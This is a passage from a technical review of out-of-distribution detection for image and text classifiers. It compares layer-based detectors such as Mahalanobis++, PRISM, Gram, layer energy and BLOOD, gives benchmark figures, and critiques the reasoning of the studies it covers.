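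The detectors scored well below the oracle, so they also failed to use evidence that was present in the layer. Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of the combined typical and unusual data, and chose how many to keep based on the test result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Without examples of the outliers, a developer cannot know which directions to keep. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are meant to find them from typical data alone, but on transformers they performed barely better than the plain Mahalanobis distance, or worse.

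With a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the Gaussian's covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike. The Gaussian fitted the training data less and less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A better fit therefore does not always improve detection, and Mahalanobis++ may work more because it discards misleading vector lengths than because it makes the vectors more Gaussian.

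Defenders of these detectors could reply that the example with dogs comes from a network with three classes, and that a network that has to separate 1,000 classes must represent far more. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pre-training on many classes helps. In Müller and Hein's tests, Mahalanobis++ accepted 37.5% of unusual images as normal with one version of ConvNeXtV2-B, and 21.0% with another that had been pre-trained on the larger ImageNet. But part of such a gain may arise because the network was pre-trained on pictures like the ones it is supposed to find unusual. Li and colleagues found that the softmax score worked much better on ImageNet-OOD for networks pre-trained on the larger ImageNet, which is where those outliers come from.

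A second reply is that an imperfect measure can still be useful. Distance from the training data often goes with a different origin, though the two are not the same. With the pre-trained ConvNeXtV2-B, for example, Mahalanobis++ missed only 1.3% of the plant and animal photographs. Li and colleagues would prefer to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution, which requires some assumption about that distribution. Their objection rules out a guarantee for these detectors, but their alternative has no guarantee either. They also did not test Mahalanobis++. Near outliers remain hard for Mahalanobis++, whose AUROC on SSB-Hard was 71.5% in Kim and Yoon's tests, compared with 73.0% for MahaVar.

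A detector might also find useful directions from the inputs it receives in use. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same corruptions, such as blur and noise, to typical and unusual images. Detectors that rely on training statistics, including Mahalanobis, ViM and nearest neighbours, fell to an AUROC of around 50%. Yet the direction from the average typical vector to the average unusual one still separated the two groups well. Their detector, DART, estimates this direction from unlabelled batches of incoming images. In the main tests, half of every batch was unusual, which makes the direction much easier to find than if unusual images were rare.

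Finally, the word "irreducible" is too strong. The oracle is linear, so it could miss outliers that surround the typical data on all sides, which a distance-based detector would catch. This may matter little in practice, because the best detector that Li and colleagues tried was always worse than the oracle on ImageNet-OOD. A more important limit is that the oracle used only the last hidden layer. Training a network to tell cats from trucks may remove the difference between cats and dogs from that layer but leave it in earlier layers, which are closer to the pixels.

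## 2022 to 2026: which layers carry the signal

Researchers have built detectors at individual layers to find evidence no longer present in the last hidden layer, but their results seem to conflict. In different studies, the best evidence was in the earliest layers, in later hidden layers or at the very end of the network. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the layers. A layer's result depends on both the rule that turns its activations into a score and the set of unusual images it is tested on.

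### Tests of single layers

Sastry and Oore ran such a test with their Gram method, which checks whether pairs of channels are active together to an extent never seen in training. They built a separate detector from each block of layers, four in the ResNet and three in the DenseNet. The lower blocks were much more informative than the higher ones for every combination of network, training data and unusual data. The difference was larger for networks trained on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The advantage of early blocks may not extend to inputs close to the training data, because the main test sets were far from it and the Gram method is weak on near outliers even when it uses all layers.

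Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the energy score, which is normally computed from the logits. They replaced the logits with the activations a_i of layer ℓ:

E_ℓ(x) = −log Σ_i exp(a_i(x)).

With this sign, a high energy is supposed to indicate an unusual input. They computed it at every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Several hidden layers detected unfamiliar subjects better than the logits did, and the best ones tended to be late in the network. The best hidden layer had an average AUROC of 90.3% on near outliers and 96.0% on far ones, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% for the logits.

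These figures show what a layer could achieve if a developer knew which one to use. Guglielmo and Masana picked the best layer after seeing its results on the unusual images. They also picked the direction of the score, because some layers gave unusual images lower energy than typical ones. An AUROC of 10% therefore counts as 90%, but a developer who expected unusual images to have high energy would get the 10%.

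Even with this advantage, the hidden layers did not always outperform the logits. Guglielmo and Masana repeated the comparison with ResNets, EfficientNet-B7 (another convolutional network) and the transformer ViT-B/16, each on four training sets. The best hidden layer beat the logits in 10 of 12 comparisons on far outliers, but in only 6 of 12 on near ones. With the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the best hidden layer reached 71.6% on near outliers, while the logits reached 80.9%.

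Early layers did well on corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 images, which show familiar subjects. The best hidden layer raised the AUROC from 71.3% to 96.7% for fog and from 56.5% to 83.0% for changed brightness. The formula may explain why. If a layer has 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid and all 65,536 activations are zero, the logarithm of the sum is 11.09. Raising one activation to 5 increases it by only 0.002, but raising all of them to 0.1 increases it by 0.1. The energy of a wide layer therefore responds strongly to changes across the whole image, such as fog or altered brightness.

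Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, reached a different conclusion after testing seven families of pretrained image encoders. One of them was CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing its vector I(x) with the vectors T(y) of phrases such as "a photo of a dog":

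p(y | x) = exp(cos(I(x), T(y)) / τ) / Σ_y′ exp(cos(I(x), T(y′)) / τ).

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, and τ is a temperature. A detector called maximum concept matching (MCM) flags an image if its highest probability is low.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues scored earlier layers of CLIP by passing each layer's output through the final projection, which normally converts only the last layer's output into a vector that can be compared with text. For ordinary classifiers, they reused the final classification head in the same way. They used ImageNet as the typical data and images of plants, animals, scenes and textures as the unusual data. Detection worked best at or near the last layer for most encoders, and at earlier layers for a few.

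| Score computed at each layer | Unusual images | Best single layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gram matrix entries outside their training range | Mostly far | Earliest blocks |
| Energy of the layer's own activations | Near and far | Later hidden layers |
| Energy of the layer's own activations | Corrupted copies | Early layers among the best |
| Class confidence through the final head | Mostly far | Last layer |

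### Why the results differ

The Gram method compares a layer's activations with training activations from the same layer, but the test on pretrained encoders used a head trained only on the last layer. Suppose an early layer outputs two numbers, close to (1, 1) for typical images and (1, 5) for unusual ones. A Mahalanobis distance fitted at that layer would separate the two groups easily. If the final head, applied to this layer, ignores the second number, both groups get the same class probabilities and the layer seems to hold no evidence of the difference.

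Meza De la Jara and colleagues found signs of this mismatch in supervised networks and in MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. When applied to the early layers, the head gave almost equal probabilities to all the classes. Its confidence score was therefore nearly the same for every image and could not separate typical images from unusual ones. This shows that the head does not work on early layers, but a different score might.

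Reusing the head is more reasonable in a transformer than in a ResNet. Each transformer block adds its output to a running total of fixed width, so the early and late layers share some directions. The stages of a ResNet have different widths, so Meza De la Jara and colleagues had to insert a random matrix to make the sizes match. They point out that the matrix roughly preserves the distances between images. But it does not align an image of a dog with the text vector for "dog", so it is unclear what the resulting confidence means.

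Which layers are most useful also depends on the kind of outlier. Meza De la Jara and colleagues matched layers of CLIP's ViT-B/16 with descriptive words and found that colours and textures were most prominent in layers 2 to 5, and objects and activities in layers 9 to 12. Far outliers often differ from the training data in colour and texture, while near outliers usually share these and differ in subject. This fits Guglielmo and Masana's tests, where hidden layers did worse on near outliers.

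Training can also change which layers are useful. Guglielmo and Masana trained new networks with an additional loss that, at every hidden convolutional layer, pushed typical images towards low energy and ImageNet pictures, used as outliers, towards high energy. With CIFAR-10 as the typical data, this raised the AUROC on far outliers to 98.5%, compared with 90.4% for the best hidden layer of an ordinary network, but classification accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.2%. Results on corrupted images were mixed. The AUROC rose from 94.2% to 99.7% for pixelated images but fell from 96.6% to 66.1% for zoom blur.

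### What averaging layers can achieve

A layer that is weaker than the final layer can still improve a combined score. Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged the confidence scores of several layers, always including the final one, and tried every combination of a given size. Combinations of three to six layers often worked best. The benefit was clearest for CLIP and small for supervised transformers. In some larger models, including CLIP's ViT-L/14, adding more layers increased the error.

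They also claim, without proof, that averaging scores across layers makes the gap between the mean scores of typical and unusual images larger than it is at any single layer. This cannot be right, because the gap between the averaged scores is the average of the gaps at each layer, which is never larger than the largest of them. If the gaps at two layers are 0.1 and 0.3, the gap between the averaged scores is 0.2.

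Averaging scores across layers can improve detection by reducing random variation, but the added layers need to provide evidence of their own, and weak ones can make detection worse. Suppose that at each of two layers, the scores of typical and unusual images are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means 1 apart. Either layer alone has an AUROC of 76%. If the layers vary independently, averaging keeps the gap between the means at 1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.71, which raises the AUROC to 84%. If the two layers always give the same score, averaging changes nothing. If the second layer is independent but does not separate the two groups, averaging halves the gap to 0.5 and the AUROC falls to 69%.

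CLIP seems to meet this condition better than the other encoders. Meza De la Jara and colleagues measured how similarly its layers respond to the same images and found that the similarity fell quickly as the layers got farther apart, yet many layers agreed on the most likely class. Supervised networks had more redundant layers. Two newer encoders trained on images and text, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, did not share CLIP's pattern, so training on both does not guarantee it.

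The table gives FPR95 for three versions of CLIP, with ImageNet as the typical data. FPR95 here is the share of unusual images accepted as typical. An automatic rule chose the combinations of layers.

| CLIP network | Layers | Plants and animals | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Last | 30.67% | 37.41% | 43.67% | 57.34% | 42.27% |
| ViT-B/16 | Several | 15.98% | 45.58% | 35.71% | 25.51% | 30.70% |
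| ViT-B/32 | Last | 33.85% | 40.99% | 46.71% | 60.90% | 45.61% |
| ViT-B/32 | Several | 12.02% | 28.98% | 35.69% | 39.36% | 29.01% |
| ViT-L/14 | Last | 24.91% | 29.58% | 35.51% | 58.65% | 37.16% |
| ViT-L/14 | Several | 25.15% | 29.21% | 35.02% | 58.99% | 37.09% |

The average error for ViT-B/16 fell by more than 11 percentage points, mostly because of textures. Error also fell on the Places scenes, but the detector accepted more of the SUN scenes than before. These results do not fit the suggestion by Meza De la Jara and colleagues that scenes benefit most because earlier layers retain layout and background. With ViT-L/14, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

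Using several layers also improved detection of near outliers. With MCM, it reduced the share accepted as normal from 79.7% to 66.7% on NINCO and from 90.5% to 82.8% on SSB-Hard, though the detector still accepted most of them in both sets.

The gains also depend on the scoring rule. With ViT-B/16 and an energy score, the detector accepted nearly all unusual images whether it used the last layer (98.7%) or several layers (98.1%). With ViT-B/32 and the highest logit as the score, the average error hardly changed (68.4% against 68.1%) and the AUROC fell slightly. Only some of the scoring rules benefited much, although Meza De la Jara and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across them.

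### Choosing layers without unusual images

The automatic rule uses only unlabelled typical images. For each combination of layers, it computes the combined scores, sorts them into the bins of a histogram and calculates the entropy

H = −Σ_b p_b log p_b,

where p_b is the share of images in bin b. It then chooses the combination with the lowest entropy. A network with 12 layers has 562 combinations of up to five layers that include the last one. Choosing among the candidates took about 50 seconds on one graphics processor.

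Low entropy means that typical images have similar scores, which should make a different score easier to notice, but it doesn't ensure that unusual images score differently. A score that is the same for every image has an entropy of zero and cannot detect anything. Suppose one combination puts 80% of typical images in one bin and 20% in another, for an entropy of 0.50, and unusual images fall into the same bins in the same proportions. Another combination spreads typical images evenly over ten bins, for an entropy of 2.30, but all the unusual images score below them. The rule chooses the first combination, even though it is no better than guessing and the second separates the groups perfectly.

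The choice of bins also affects the result. With the 1,000 classes and temperature of 1 that Meza De la Jara and colleagues used, an MCM probability cannot exceed 0.74%. Even 128 equal bins between 0 and 1 would put every image in the first bin, so the bins have to cover a narrower range. If they stretch from the lowest to the highest observed score, one image with an extreme score can leave all the others in a single bin. The entropy then falls to nearly zero, although the ranking of the other images has not changed.

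For both ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, layer combinations with lower entropy tended to have lower error. Entropy also did better than other statistics, such as the standard deviation of the class probabilities. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that choosing layers at random gave similar results on average, but with much more variation. This evidence supports using entropy to avoid bad combinations in CLIP, but not as a general measure of how well a layer detects unusual inputs.

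The best combinations also depended on the typical data. Meza De la Jara and colleagues ranked combinations by their measured error for ImageNet and for Pascal-VOC, a collection of photographs of common objects. Within each data set, the ten best combinations shared many layers, but only four combinations were among the 50 best for both data sets. These four had an average FPR95 of 30.0%, compared with 28.8% for combinations selected separately for each data set with the entropy rule. This small difference suggests that a fixed combination can sometimes work, although finding these four required unusual images.

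#### Artificial outliers and combined energies

Another approach uses artificial outliers to select the layer. FeatNorm, which Yu, Shin and colleagues proposed in 2023, selects one block of a network and uses the size of its activations as the score. According to Krumpl and colleagues, it makes the outliers by rearranging pieces of typical images like a jigsaw. In their tests on CIFAR-10, FeatNorm had an average AUROC of 93.3%, the second-highest of 23 detectors. On photographs from industrial inspection, the artificial outliers were a poor substitute for the real ones, and FeatNorm averaged 36.0%, which means it generally scored unusual images as more typical than the typical ones.

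A developer could also avoid choosing by using the energies of all the layers together. Guglielmo and Masana collected them into a short vector with one number per layer and tried three ways of measuring how unusual the vector was. These are the AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Score | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| Best hidden layer, chosen using the outliers | 90.3% | 96.0% |
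| All layers, Mahalanobis distance | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| All layers, distance to nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| All layers, reconstruction error | 81.8% | 86.2% |

None of the three combinations matched the logits on average. The Mahalanobis version beat them on handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, but its AUROC on scenes was 63.7%, compared with 89.3% for the logits. Guglielmo and Masana attribute the gains to nearest neighbours in their text, which contradicts their table. Individual layers contained good evidence that these combinations lost.

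Adaptive temperature scaling (ATS) also uses activation statistics from several layers. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests with a CIFAR-10 network, it detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 92.5% for the softmax probability. On CIFAR-100 images, which are near outliers, ATS reached 80.1%, compared with 87.2% for the softmax probability. The additional layers again helped with far outliers but not near ones.

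### Medical images and fitted weights

Medical images give a stronger reason to use earlier layers. Krumpl and colleagues tested detectors on OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark of microscope images of tissue, video frames from keyhole surgery and brain scans. One detector was the Mahalanobis ensemble, Lee and colleagues' original design with layer weights fitted on real unusual images. The table gives AUROCs averaged over near, far and very different test sets.

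| Detector | Layers used | Tissue | Surgery | Brain scans | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | Output | 64.2% | 40.0% | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis | Last hidden | 78.1% | 73.7% | 98.7% | 89.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Last hidden | 80.7% | 71.7% | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| Gram | All | 89.5% | 36.5% | 99.4% | 85.6% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | Several, fitted weights | 96.9% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 54.4% |

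On tissue and surgery, the ensemble did far better than any detector that used only the last hidden layer. The near outliers in these tests may explain why. For tissue, they come from other parts of the same collection, and for surgery, from videos of other procedures or with different instruments. Differences in staining, equipment or lighting can change an image's colour and texture without changing its general subject, and early layers respond to such changes. But the Gram method also uses early layers and did worse than guessing on surgery, so using them does not guarantee good detection.

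The ensemble averaged 98.41% over the three medical tasks but only 54.41% on ImageNet, hardly better than guessing. The plain Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer reached 89.83% on ImageNet, so combining layers with fitted weights lost most of the available signal.

Krumpl and colleagues traced this to the images used to fit the weights. They fitted weights for the four stages of a ResNet on one unusual data set at a time, then tested them on all the others. The early stages received the most weight for tissue, the middle stages for surgery, and the later stages for ImageNet. The weights also differed between SSB-Hard and NINCO, although both contain near outliers for ImageNet.

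Such weights can fail when later unusual images differ from those used for fitting. Suppose the unusual images used for fitting score higher than typical images at the first layer but the same at the second. The regression then puts all its weight on the first layer. If later unusual images differ from typical ones only at the second layer, the AUROC is 50%, however large that difference is. The ensemble's medical results are therefore good evidence that the inner layers hold a useful signal, but they do not show that a developer could find it without suitable examples.

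### PRISM: joining the layers before measuring

Krumpl and colleagues designed PRISM to use several layers without fitting weights to outliers. It averages the activations at the end of each ResNet stage, or usually at every second block of a transformer, which gives one summary z_ℓ(x) per chosen layer. PRISM divides each summary by its length and joins the results into one vector:

z(x) = [z₁(x)/|z₁(x)|, …, z_L(x)/|z_L(x)|].

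For ResNet-50, this vector has 3,840 numbers. PRISM then finds the 512 directions in which the training vectors vary most. If μ is the average training vector and the columns of W are these directions, it splits each input, much as ViM does, into a part u inside this subspace and a residual r outside it:

u(x) = Wᵀ(z(x) − μ),

r(x) = z(x) − μ − W u(x).

Within the subspace, PRISM measures s_proj(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance from u(x) to the nearest class mean, with one covariance matrix for all the classes. Outside the subspace, it measures the squared length of the residual, s_res(x) = |r(x)|². The final score is

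S(x) = −s_proj(x) · s_res(x),

so typical images have scores closer to zero. PRISM estimates all these quantities from typical training images and uses the same settings for every task.

PRISM needs no constant to balance the distance and the residual because it multiplies them. Measuring the residual in other units would multiply every score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But a small value of one can offset a large value of the other. Suppose a typical image has a distance of 500 and a residual of 0.1, giving a product of 50. An image with a distance of 2,000 and a residual of 0.01 has a product of 20, so it scores as more typical than the first image even though it is much farther from every class.

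The two parts worked best on different data. On the medical images, the residual alone had an average AUROC of 95.7% and the distance alone 91.4%. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the distance reached 89.9% and the residual 76.4%. Their product scored 94.9% on the medical images and 89.9% on ImageNet, close to the better part's score in each case, and it was the best choice over all the benchmarks. A developer who does not know which kind of difference to expect can therefore use both with little loss in AUROC.

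#### Where the improvement comes from

Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with simpler versions, averaging the results over ImageNet and the medical and industrial benchmarks:

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++, last hidden layer | 88.37% | 39.44% |
| Mahalanobis++ at each layer, plain average | 90.12% | 32.06% |
| Mahalanobis distance on the joined vector | 92.81% | 24.84% |
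| PRISM | 93.47% | 23.65% |
| PRISM without dividing each summary by its length | 87.87% | 36.82% |

Most of the improvement came from using several layers and combining their activations before measuring. The subspace and residual added less than one percentage point of AUROC. A joint measurement can detect a mismatch between layers that separate measurements miss, such as one high and one low value at two layers whose values nearly always rise and fall together.

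Dividing each summary by its length was essential, because otherwise layers with large activations dominate the joined vector. But layers can still have unequal influence, because their variances can differ. Vectors of length 1 have a total variance of 1 − |m|², where m is their average. If one layer's vectors point in nearly the same direction and |m| is 0.99, their variance is about 0.02. If another layer's vectors are more varied and |m| is 0.6, their variance is 0.64, about 32 times as much. The main subspace would then come mostly from the second layer, leaving much of the first layer's variation in the residual. If early layers vary less, this could help explain why the residual was so useful on medical images.

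The average AUROC stayed between 93.0% and 93.5% whether PRISM used 128, 256, 512 or 768 directions. PRISM added less than 1% to the running time of ResNet-50 when the network processed at least 16 images at once, because pooling had already reduced the layers' activations to short vectors.

#### Comparison with 22 other detectors

Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 detectors on ten tasks in three areas. These are the average AUROCs for some of them:

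| Detector | Natural images | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 90.36% | 94.86% | 96.56% | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.16% | 84.09% | 96.12% | 89.13% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble | 74.82% | 98.41% | 93.81% | 89.01% |
| ViM | 85.19% | 81.02% | 94.54% | 86.92% |
| Gram | 87.46% | 75.12% | 97.55% | 86.71% |
| ATS | 82.47% | 76.51% | 87.63% | 82.20% |
| Highest softmax probability | 81.49% | 57.82% | 73.06% | 70.79% |
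| FeatNorm | 80.09% | 54.63% | 35.99% | 56.90% |

PRISM's average was 4.79 percentage points above the next-best detector's, but the Mahalanobis ensemble, with the help of real outliers, did better on medical images, and the Gram method did slightly better on industrial ones. Of the other networks tested on industrial images, Gram also led on ConvNeXt-S, a newer convolutional network, but PRISM led clearly on a compact transformer (94.7% against 88.8%).

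PRISM also had the best average rank across 140 pairings of a network or task with an unusual data set, at 3.04, compared with 6.29 for Gram and 6.33 for Mahalanobis++. Krumpl and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant. But many of the pairings share networks or images, so they provide less evidence than 140 independent tests would.

The developers ran the comparison themselves and added some of the test sets. For natural images, the "extreme" sets that they added to the standard near and far ones make up a third of each average. Their detailed results make it possible to recalculate the averages without the extreme sets:

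| Training data | PRISM | Best of the other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 92.0% (nearest neighbours) |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.3% | 81.5% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 85.2% | 86.6% (Mahalanobis++) |

PRISM would still have the highest average over the three, 86.2% compared with 85.7% for relative Mahalanobis, but its lead on natural images would shrink from about three percentage points to half a point. Its large advantage on medical images is harder to attribute to the choice of extreme sets alone, because the inner layers also made a large difference to the Mahalanobis ensemble there.

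PRISM does worse than other methods mostly on near outliers. With ResNet-50 on SSB-Hard, PRISM had an AUROC of 68.8%, while relative Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++ both reached about 75%. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, PRISM detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 70.6%, compared with 78.5% for the softmax probability. If near outliers resemble typical images in the early layers, measurements from those layers mainly add noise to the evidence from the last layer.

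Krumpl and colleagues examined the outliers that PRISM most confidently accepted. Some SSB-Hard images barely differed from ImageNet's classes. For example, PRISM matched a cruise liner with the class "ocean liner", and a picture labelled "black olives" with "pizza", because the olives were on a pizza. Such overlaps limit the score that any detector can reasonably achieve on SSB-Hard, but they do not explain why PRISM did worse than relative Mahalanobis and Mahalanobis++, which were tested on the same images.

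## 2023 to 2026: the shape of an input's path through the layers

PRISM measures several layers together, but the order in which it joins them doesn't affect its scores. Other researchers have asked whether an input's path, meaning how its activations change from one layer to the next, can itself be evidence that the input is unusual.

### One point per layer

Dadalto and colleagues proposed in 2023 to turn each input into a curve with one point per layer. They first average the training activations of each class y at each layer ℓ to get a class mean μ_ℓ,y. For a new input, they project the layer's vector z_ℓ onto each class mean, which measures how far the vector reaches in that direction. They then weight the projections by the class probabilities p_y that the network predicts:

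d_ℓ(x) = Σ_y p_y(x) · |z_ℓ(x)| · cos(z_ℓ(x), μ_ℓ,y).

Suppose a layer's vector is (3, 4), and the mean of class A lies along the first axis and the mean of class B along the second. The vector's projections onto those two directions are 3 and 4. If the network gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, the layer score is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1.

The logits count as one more layer, so ResNet-50 produces a curve of six points: the four stages, the averaged last stage and the logits. To put the layers on one scale, the method divides each score by the highest value that any training image reached at that layer. This gives a rescaled curve u(x). If ū is the average of the rescaled training curves, the final score is the inner product

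s(x) = u₁(x)ū₁ + u₂(x)ū₂ + … + u_m(x)ū_m,

where m is the number of points. A high score counts as typical. The method needs no unusual examples and no covariance matrices, and Dadalto and colleagues found that a hundredth of the training curves was enough to compute the average.

They compared it with twelve other detectors on ImageNet, using plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures as the unusual images. The table gives the average share of unusual images accepted as typical, with the AUROC in brackets. The last column shows results for whichever of the twelve accepted the fewest unusual images.

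| Network | Curve | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.5% (94.5%) | ReAct, 32.2% (93.0%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.8% (93.2%) | DICE, 39.9% (89.3%) |
| BiT-S-101 | 36.9% (90.0%) | Igeood, 52.1% (85.3%) |
| MobileNetV3 | 49.7% (87.8%) | Highest logit, 69.8% (81.0%) |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.3% (86.8%) | Igeood, 41.2% (86.8%) |

The DICE detector removes some of the weights between the last hidden layer and the logits. The curve did best on all four convolutional networks but not on the transformer. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the curve averaged an AUROC of 96.8% over seven unusual sets, compared with 94.4% for ReAct. On CIFAR-100, the set most similar to CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours did slightly better than the curve (89.8% against 89.4%).

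These results predate Mahalanobis++ and PRISM, and some of the competing methods' scores look weak. The plain Mahalanobis distance accepted 83.4% of unusual images with this ResNet-50, while Müller and Hein measured 49.5% with another version of the network and other test sets. In the published results for BiT-S-101, DICE and ViM also have identical figures on all four test sets, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

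### Whether the inner product measures shape

Dadalto and colleagues describe the curves of unusual images as abnormal in both shape and magnitude, but their score is a weighted sum of layer scores, which they acknowledge is equivalent to a linear model. The weights come from the average training curve, so they are not fitted to unusual images. However, in a weighted sum, a high value at one layer can offset a low value at another.

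Suppose the average training curve is (0.5, 0.6, 0.8). The table compares the curves of three inputs with this average, using the inner product and cosine similarity, which ignores a curve's scale.

| Input curve | Inner product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.6, 0.7), rising like the average | 1.17 | 0.998 |
| (1.0, 0.9, 0.2), falling | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| (0.25, 0.3, 0.4), same shape at half the height | 0.63 | 1.00 |

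The second curve, which falls, has the wrong shape, but the inner product scores it as more typical than the first, so any threshold that accepts the first curve also accepts the second. Cosine similarity clearly separates the two, but it gives a perfect score to the third curve, which the inner product would flag as too low.

The order of the layers does not affect either measure. Reversing the layers in both the average curve and the input gives the same products and the same sum.

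The rescaling also has the weakness that one extreme training image can sharply reduce a layer's influence. Suppose typical images score about 5 at some layer and the highest training value is 10. The rescaled value is 0.5, and the layer contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to a typical total. If a single training image had reached 50, the rescaled value would be 0.1 and the contribution 0.01, which is 25 times smaller.

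Dadalto and colleagues also tried standard outlier detectors on the curves of a DenseNet-121, and compared the results with their layer score at the last hidden layer alone:

| Score | AUROC | Unusual images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 90.5% | 34.7% |
| Inner product with the average curve | 92.4% | 31.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | 87.0% | 39.2% |
| Euclidean distance | 86.9% | 39.6% |
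| Isolation forest | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.1% | 59.7% |

The distances depend on a curve's shape, yet they did worse than the last hidden layer alone. Dadalto and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because the layer scores depend on one another in sequence. That does not explain the Mahalanobis result well, since this distance accounts for correlations between layers. Another possible reason is that a distance also increases when projections are unusually strong, while the inner product penalises only weak ones. If unusual images mostly have weak projections, the height of the curve matters more than its shape.

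The gain over the last hidden layer also came mainly from the texture test set. The share of textures accepted fell from 31.2% to 11.7%, but the share of plants and animals accepted rose from 21.1% to 34.3%. When Dadalto and colleagues built the curve from Mahalanobis distances on ViT-B/16, it also accepted far fewer textures than the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer (20.9% against 53.7%), but more images from each of the other three sets. Earlier layers respond strongly to texture, so the benefit may come simply from including those layers.

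### How sharply one layer responds to another

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, studied the steps between layers in text classifiers. They expected training to make these steps smooth for typical texts, so that a slight change in one layer's output causes only a slight change in the next. If h_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ, their score for the step to the next layer is

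φ_ℓ(x) = Σ_i Σ_j (∂h_ℓ+1,i / ∂h_ℓ,j)².

Each derivative gives the rate at which one number in the next layer changes with one number in the current layer. The derivatives form the Jacobian matrix J, and φ is the sum of its squared entries. A high φ means that small changes in the current layer can cause large changes in the next, and the input is treated as unusual.

Suppose a layer takes a single number h and outputs h². The derivative is 2h, so φ is 0.04 at h = 0.1 and 36 at h = 3. The method needs non-linear layers, because a layer that only multiplied its input by a constant would give every input the same score.

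RoBERTa and ELECTRA, the two language models in the tests, have 768 numbers per token at each layer. A full Jacobian between two layers has 589,824 entries even for one token. Jelenić and colleagues use only the token that represents the whole text, and they estimate the sum with M pairs of random vectors v and w:

φ̂ = (1/M) Σ (wᵀ J v)².

Each term measures how far the output moves along w when the input moves along v. If J is [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]], the exact value is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. If the entries of v and w are randomly 1 or −1, a term is either (2 + 0.5)² = 6.25 or (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25 with equal probability, and the average is 4.25. The researchers used 50 pairs with normally distributed entries. If the products wᵀJv are roughly normal, the estimate has a standard error of about 20%, which can hide small differences between texts.

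The method, called BLOOD, needs the network's weights but none of its training data, which helps with published models whose training data are secret. A user still needs some typical texts to set a threshold. Jelenić and colleagues trained both models on eight classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and patents, and used sentences from a large general collection as the unusual texts. These are the AUROCs averaged over the eight tasks:

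| Detector | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 78.5% | 80.3% |
| Energy | 83.4% | 82.0% |
| Smoothness, average of all steps | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Smoothness, last step only | 80.6% | 87.0% |
| Mahalanobis, needs training data | 92.5% | 90.0% |

Jelenić and colleagues report that BLOOD outperforms other detectors that need no training data. On average, this held for ELECTRA, but the energy score did better on RoBERTa. Results varied between tasks. With ELECTRA on patents, the last-step version of BLOOD reached 96.7%, compared with 78.6% for the softmax probability. With RoBERTa on news topics, it reached 62.0%, compared with 73.6% for the softmax probability. The Mahalanobis distance beat both versions of BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task.

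The last step alone did better than the average of all steps, so following the whole path did not help here. Jelenić and colleagues link this to training, which changed the upper layers most. They also found that, with ELECTRA, a typical text moved farther during training than an unusual one at least 77% of the time in every task, averaged over the layers. This fits the idea that training smooths the region around typical texts and leaves the rest mostly unchanged.

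With RoBERTa, the share was only between 34% and 56% on the four most complex tasks. The researchers suggest that learning a hard task also makes the steps sharper for unusual texts. To test this, they reduced three of the tasks to two classes each. BLOOD's AUROC fell in five of the six cases, most sharply on patents with ELECTRA (from 96.7% to 71.7%). On the same task, the AUROC of the softmax probability rose from 78.6% to 93.2%.

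The results also depended on the kind of outlier. When Jelenić and colleagues trained RoBERTa on half the topics of a newsgroup collection and tested it on the other half, BLOOD reached 61.6% and the softmax probability 69.5%. When they trained it on film reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews, BLOOD reached 62.7% and the softmax probability 54.3%. Neither detector was reliable in either test. One likely reason for the reversal is that Yelp reviews are longer and give more clues, so the classifier was more accurate on them than on its own test data.

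### Class routes and surprising steps

Smoothness describes how a layer treats inputs close to x, not the route that x itself takes through the layers. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, July 2026) studies that route. It keeps a whole vector for every layer of an image encoder instead of a single score. The paper shares three authors with the earlier *Mysteries of the Deep*, which averaged the scores of CLIP's layers.

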